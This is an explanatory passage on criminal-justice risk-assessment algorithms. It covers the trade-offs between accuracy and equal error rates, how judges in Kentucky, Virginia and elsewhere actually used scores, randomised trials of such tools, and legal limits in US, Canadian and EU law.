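The search also produced 78 models. Two picked at random would give a randomly chosen person the same label 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people. For the rest, the label depended on which model the prison used. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table converts their results into numbers per 1,000 releases, about 290 of which were followed by a return to prison.

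| Model | Wrongly labelled high-risk | Returned to prison but labelled low-risk | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 37 | 244 | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| New points system | 305 | 49 | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 197 | 90 | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

RisCanvi missed 84 per cent of the people who returned to prison, and the lowest-score policy missed 31 per cent. But the policy also wrongly labelled many more people high-risk, so its overall accuracy was almost the same as RisCanvi's, at about 71 per cent. Some of those people might lose a chance of parole. A smaller gap between groups can therefore come with a heavier burden on prisoners in general. Whether the new model is better depends on how the harm of wrongly labelling someone high-risk compares with the harm of missing someone who will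 commit another crime.

### When the trade-off binds

A court has to give up some accuracy to equalise error rates only if its tool is already about as good as the available information allows. Otherwise, as in Catalonia, a designer may find a more accurate model with a smaller gap in error rates. The designer can check by training many models, recording the accuracy and error-rate gap of each, and seeing whether any beats the current tool on one measure without doing worse on the other.

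The Broward figures suggest that a designer should try improving the inputs before changing anybody's label by lot. Removing Jabri's neighbourhood variables lowered accuracy by about 0.04 points for each point by which it narrowed the gap in false positive rates. The lottery applied to ProPublica's counts lowered it by about 0.16 points, four times as much, although it also equalised the false negative rates. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

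A single threshold tends to produce unequal error rates whenever risk is distributed differently in the two groups, so more accurate models would shrink the gap but not usually close it. Predictions of re-arrest have also improved little. COMPAS is right about 65 per cent of the time, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues' new model ranked defendants only slightly better than COMPAS. Once a designer has dropped the inputs that add little and searched for alternative models, a court that still wants equal error rates has to detain some lower-risk people, release some higher-risk people, or both.

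## How do judges and the law limit what a fairer score can do?

Judges can follow a score, ignore it or follow it only for some defendants, so equalising its error rates does not determine whom a court detains. The law also restricts the methods a designer can use. The most direct way to equalise error rates is to set separate thresholds for Black and white defendants, but this would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

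### What judges did with scores in Kentucky and Virginia

Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. The law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could override it. Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million cases to compare bail decisions before and after the change. Judges set bail differently, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new arrests before trial also rose. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges returned to their earlier habits.

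White defendants gained more than Black defendants. Narayanan quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within a county, release increased by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. The 2011 law also changed other parts of Kentucky's criminal justice system, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score.

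Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) compared Kentucky defendants at the same risk level and found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. According to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Green's *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020) cites Albright as evidence that the score widened racial disparities. But the overrides could also continue an earlier disparity, if judges already treated similar Black and white defendants differently before 2011.

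Virginia introduced a score at sentencing, mainly to divert lower-risk people convicted of non-violent offences from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used both states as case studies in a policy brief. In later work on Virginia, they found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they detected no fall in imprisonment or reoffending. Part of the reason was that young adults tend to have high scores, but judges often treat youth as grounds for leniency. They estimated that if judges had followed the tool fully, the racial gap might have grown slightly, and the largest change would have been a rise in imprisonment among defendants under 23 relative to older ones.

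Judges elsewhere have also departed from recommendations. According to Green, judges in Cook County, Illinois, did so 85 per cent of the time and released far fewer people than the tool recommended. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports a federal judge's finding that local judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected pretrial staff's release recommendations up to 66 per cent of the time.

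### From the score's errors to the court's errors

Consider only the defendants who would not be re-arrested if released. Let F be the share of them whom the score labels high-risk. Let h be the share of those high-risk people whom judges detain, and l the share of the low-risk people whom judges detain. The court's own false positive rate is then

F × h + (1 − F) × l

A designer can make the score's false positive rate, F, the same for every race, but the shares of high-risk and low-risk defendants who are detained, h and l, depend on the judges. Suppose F is 30 per cent for both races, and judges detain 80 per cent of the people labelled high-risk. If they also detain 20 per cent of low-risk Black defendants and 10 per cent of low-risk white defendants, the court's false positive rate is 38 per cent for Black defendants and 31 per cent for white defendants.

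The rates can differ even if every judge treats the races alike. The next example has the same geographical pattern as Kentucky, and F is again 30 per cent for everyone. Rural judges detain exactly the people labelled high-risk, while city judges ignore the score and detain half of all defendants.

| Defendants who would not be re-arrested | Rural county | City | Detained in total |
|---|---|---|---|
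| 100 white defendants | 24 of 80 detained | 10 of 20 detained | 34 |
| 100 Black defendants | 6 of 20 detained | 40 of 80 detained | 46 |

City judges ignore the score, so no further adjustment to it would close this 12-point gap. Persuading them to use it would close the gap completely.

Research that Green cites suggests that judges can also respond to scores differently depending on the defendant's race. Judges in Broward County penalised Black defendants more than white defendants for scoring just above the medium- and high-risk cutoffs. In two experiments, a tool's advice to raise a risk estimate influenced people more when the defendant was Black.

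### Randomised trials

A court's errors are harder to measure than a score's, because no one can observe whether a person in jail would have been safe to release. A randomised trial can solve part of this problem, for example by providing a score in a randomly chosen half of a court's 2,000 cases.

| Cases | Detained | Released and re-arrested |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 without a score | 200 | 120 |
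| 1,000 with a score | 180 | 125 |

On average, the two halves contain the same number of people who would be re-arrested if released. With the score, five more of those people went free, so the judge detained five fewer of them. The judge detained 20 fewer people in total, which means 15 fewer people who would not have been re-arrested. Researchers can therefore estimate the change in needless detentions without knowing which detentions were needless. The calculation assumes that the score affects later arrests only through the judge's decision.

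James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test the effect of giving judges scores from the Public Safety Assessment. Their first analysis, published in 2023, covered about 1,900 cases. The scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, though they may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men the tool rated as risky. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions about cash bail. Following the recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The trial took place in only one county and could have missed small effects.

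These results are much less encouraging than some simulations. Narayanan cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that using algorithmic predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Those gains depend on somebody acting on the predictions. But in another study Narayanan cites, 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used information it lacked.

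### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan concludes that judging an algorithm's fairness by its statistics is a category error. Fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution, its officials, the people they judge and the society around them. On this view, researchers should study how to design that system, using the methods of social science as well as mathematics.

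Narayanan shows how much the usual question leaves out by imagining that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime that has not happened, or to a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge. Someone would also still have to choose a threshold. Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Answers to hypothetical questions are uncertain evidence, but they bear on how many people a court should detain, which comparing error rates cannot settle.

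A defender of statistical tests can accept all this and still reject the phrase "category error". An inaccurate breathalyser would make the enforcement of a drink-driving law unjust, even though the device's accuracy does not determine whether the law itself is just. The same applies to scores, especially where officials act on them automatically, as Kentucky has done with some low-risk defendants. In the formula above, if officials detain everyone labelled high-risk and nobody else, h is 1, l is 0, and the court's false positive rate equals the score's. Narayanan accepts error rates as a diagnostic that may reveal discrimination in the larger system, which is close to Fleisher's view of fairness measures as evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much effort researchers should spend on the statistics.

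### Green on the limits of reform

Green goes further and argues that risk tools are a poor way to reduce imprisonment and may help to preserve it. In Green's view, a tool shifts discretion to the people who define risk, fill in the questionnaire, set the thresholds and respond to the score, whereas supporters expect it to replace biased discretion with an objective procedure.

Thresholds are the clearest example, because changing what a tool recommends does not require making its predictions less accurate. In some tools, the highest risk category corresponds to a re-arrest rate as low as 3.8 per cent. In New Jersey, several defendants on gun charges were released and then arrested again. The state attorney general's office then pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017, the American immigration enforcement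 agency changed its tool to recommend detention in every case.

Green also objects that a score directs attention to the individual. Better housing, health care and employment could lower risk across a population, but a court with a list of high-risk people is more likely to consider detaining them. The detentions may also seem more legitimate if the procedure looks neutral. Green compares this to the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which Congress passed partly to reduce racial disparities by limiting judges' discretion. The law shifted power to prosecutors, and both imprisonment and racial disparities increased.

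Green interprets the impossibility theorems similarly. Calibration expresses formal equality (treating people with the same risk alike), and equal error rates express substantive equality (similar outcomes for groups). On this reading, the theorems prove that formal equality produces substantive inequality in an unequal society. But another of Green's examples undermines this interpretation. A perfect predictor would have error rates of zero for every race and would still label more Black defendants high-risk if more of them were going to reoffend. Equal error rates are therefore compatible with the unequal outcomes that concern Green.

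The available studies also do not show that risk tools generally worsen racial disparities. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024) summarises a systematic review of 21 articles about real decisions. Ten found no effect on racial or ethnic disparities, eight found a decrease and three found a possible increase. In one of those three, white people on probation received the longer sentences. Most of the studies were methodologically weak, though. Only five of the 18 that found no increase, and one of the three that found a possible increase, received a strong rating for quality.

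The review does not address Green's claim about legitimacy, because a tool could narrow disparities and still discourage larger reforms. Narayanan notes that this kind of claim is hard to test. New Jersey is a partial counterexample. It adopted the Public Safety Assessment as part of a reform that nearly eliminated money bail, and its jails afterwards held far fewer people awaiting trial. Green would accept some use of prediction if courts responded to risk with support, which Mayson also proposes.

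### State v. Loomis

Defendants have had little success challenging risk scores in American courts. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its investigation. Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two related charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, the sentencing judge mentioned the rating, and he received six years in prison.

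Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS should not have considered his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. *Algorithms in the Justice System* summarises the ruling as finding that his inability to examine the "black box" did not deny him due process. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

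The ruling still bars judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and requires them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must include a warning to judges that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. This warning was, in effect, the court's response to unequal error rates, but it does not include the size of the gap or any guidance on whether to adjust for it or in which direction. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

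Legislatures can require more openness than the court did in *Loomis*. A 2019 Idaho law opens the workings of pretrial risk tools to public inspection and stops developers from claiming trade secrecy to withhold them from defendants.

### McCleskey v. Kemp and the intent rule

Loomis's main argument was about due process. A defendant alleging racial discrimination would have to rely on the US Constitution's equal protection clause and would face the rule in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man, received a death sentence in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers presented a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjustment for other case features, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black.

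The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid and upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that McCleskey "must prove that the decisionmakers in his case acted with discriminatory purpose". Under an earlier case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), officials have such a purpose only if they chose a policy because of its harm to a group, and knowing about the harm is not enough.

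ProPublica's figures would not meet this standard. COMPAS does not use race, and a county can say it bought the tool to predict re-arrest. A court that kept the tool after learning of the gap would have acted in spite of the harm, which *Feeney* allows.

Green hopes that scores will make such evidence harder to dismiss. Powell's opinion defended some variation between cases as a necessary result of discretion, and a standard formula weakens that defence. But judges still exercise much discretion over scores, as Kentucky and Cook County illustrate, and even a fully automatic rule would survive a challenge under *McCleskey* unless somebody proved a discriminatory purpose.

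States can adopt a different rule. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistical evidence of racial disparities to challenge charges, convictions and sentences without proving intent. The legislature wrote it partly to reject *McCleskey*.

### Why race-specific thresholds face strict scrutiny

The intent rule protects a tool that ignores race, but a court that sets a separate threshold for each race openly classifies people. American courts then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The test applies whether the policy is meant to help or harm a minority.

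Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated detention thresholds for Broward County of 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. A government that used these thresholds would have to defend jailing a white defendant with a 20 per cent risk while releasing a Black defendant with a 30 per cent risk. The white defendant could sue, and would not need to prove hostility because the rule itself mentions race. Changing labels by a separate lottery for each race would raise the same problem.

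In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court said that, apart from diversity in university admissions, which it rejected in that case, its precedents had recognised only two compelling interests for race-based government action. One is to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The other is to prevent imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The cycle-of-deprivation argument fits neither well because it appeals to the combined effects of poverty, segregation and past policy, and the Court has long refused to accept general discrimination in society as a reason for racial classifications. A county might have a better case for discounting drug arrests of Black residents if a court had found that its police made those arrests unlawfully, but that is much narrower than setting a different threshold for every Black defendant.

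The restriction also protects Black defendants. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court condemned an expert's testimony, given at a death-penalty hearing, that a man was more likely to be violent because he was Black. A rule that let courts use race whenever it improved predictions could raise Black defendants' scores as well as lower them.

### Where the doctrine fits badly

Huq argues that the two main ideas in equal protection law, intent and classification, suit human officials better than algorithms. When an officer stops somebody, a court can at least ask about the officer's motives. A tool has none, and its designers may not have wished to harm anyone even if its effects are severe. Designers can also satisfy the ban on classification without changing much, because after they delete race from a model, other inputs such as postcode and arrest history can together carry most of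 the same information. In Huq's view, the law therefore tests whether race appears in the formula and neglects whether the tool deepens racial stratification.

Hellman thinks the law allows more than designers usually assume. Police may describe a suspect's race without facing strict scrutiny, so not every official use of race counts as a suspect classification. Hellman argues that a designer may also use race inside a model to decide how much weight to give other facts, as in the earlier example of unstable housing. A court can still apply one threshold to the resulting scores, so that it treats people with the same estimated risk alike.

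The distinction makes moral sense, but a court might not accept it. Two defendants who gave identical answers could still receive different scores because of race, and Hellman wrote before the 2023 admissions decision. It is safer to use race when testing a tool and leave it out of the tool itself. A designer could drop neighbourhood variables that add little accuracy, or compare several equally accurate models and choose the one with the smallest error gap, and then apply the same formula to everyone. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld race-neutral admissions rules at a selective school even though officials had wanted more diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The ruling gives this approach some support, although a school admissions case may not predict how judges would view detention.

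### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A disparate-impact rule prohibits policies that harm one group more than another without adequate justification, regardless of intent. It is the part of American discrimination law closest to a requirement of equal error rates. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution contains no such rule, so any federal duty has to come from statutes and regulations.

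For courts and police departments that receive federal money, the main source of disparate-impact liability was Justice Department regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations, which left enforcement mostly to the department. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI disparate-impact rules in December 2025.

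A county is therefore unlikely to face federal action over unequal error rates, and it runs a real risk of being sued if it equalises them with race-specific thresholds. State law may still require the county to address unequal error rates, but no state can authorise a racial classification that the federal Constitution forbids.

### Canada: a duty to test the tool

The Supreme Court of Canada took another approach in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that the federal prison service used to assess risks such as violent reoffending. Researchers had developed the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and the service had known since 2000 about concerns that they might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

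The court found that the service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. It rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including his discrimination claim, because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The court did not ban the tools, but the service had to investigate whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners and change or abandon them if they did not.

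*Ewert* puts the burden of checking a tool on the institution that uses it, whereas an American defendant would have to prove a discriminatory purpose. But the institution's duty is to check accuracy, which is closer to Northpointe's standard than to ProPublica's. A tool that predicted equally well for Indigenous and other prisoners could satisfy that duty and still have unequal false positive rates.

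Canada has no law written specifically for risk-assessment tools. The Law Commission of Ontario, a law-reform body, examined them in an issue paper, *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (2025). Its final report on the wider subject, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), appeared in October 2026 after consultations that reached more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). In the report's executive summary, quoted in So's *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (2026), the Commission warns that the risks of criminal AI systems "affect racialized and low income communities most acutely".

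The Law Commission of Ontario's report makes 29 recommendations. According to its *Project Overview*, they include provincial legislation, a public register of AI systems, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body. The commission also wants compulsory disclosure when the justice system uses AI, continuing audits, and more legal aid funding so that defence lawyers can challenge AI evidence. These measures would help someone in Loomis's position find out how a score worked. They do not define fairness statistically, so an auditor would still have to choose between calibration and equal error rates. A provincial law would also not govern the federal prisons at issue in *Ewert*.

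### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies crime-prediction systems as either banned or high-risk. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

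Most reoffending scores probably fall outside the ban because they also use a criminal record. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if law-enforcement authorities, including those that carry out criminal sentences, use it to assess the risk of reoffending based on more than profiling. A simple points system may fall outside the Act if people wrote all its rules by hand, because the Act's definition of AI excludes such systems.

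The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system performs for the groups it is meant to assess, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. Developers may process sensitive information such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. The Act does not require equal error rates, calibration or any other particular fairness measure.

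Under the original text, these duties applied from 2 August 2026, and public authorities had until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind.
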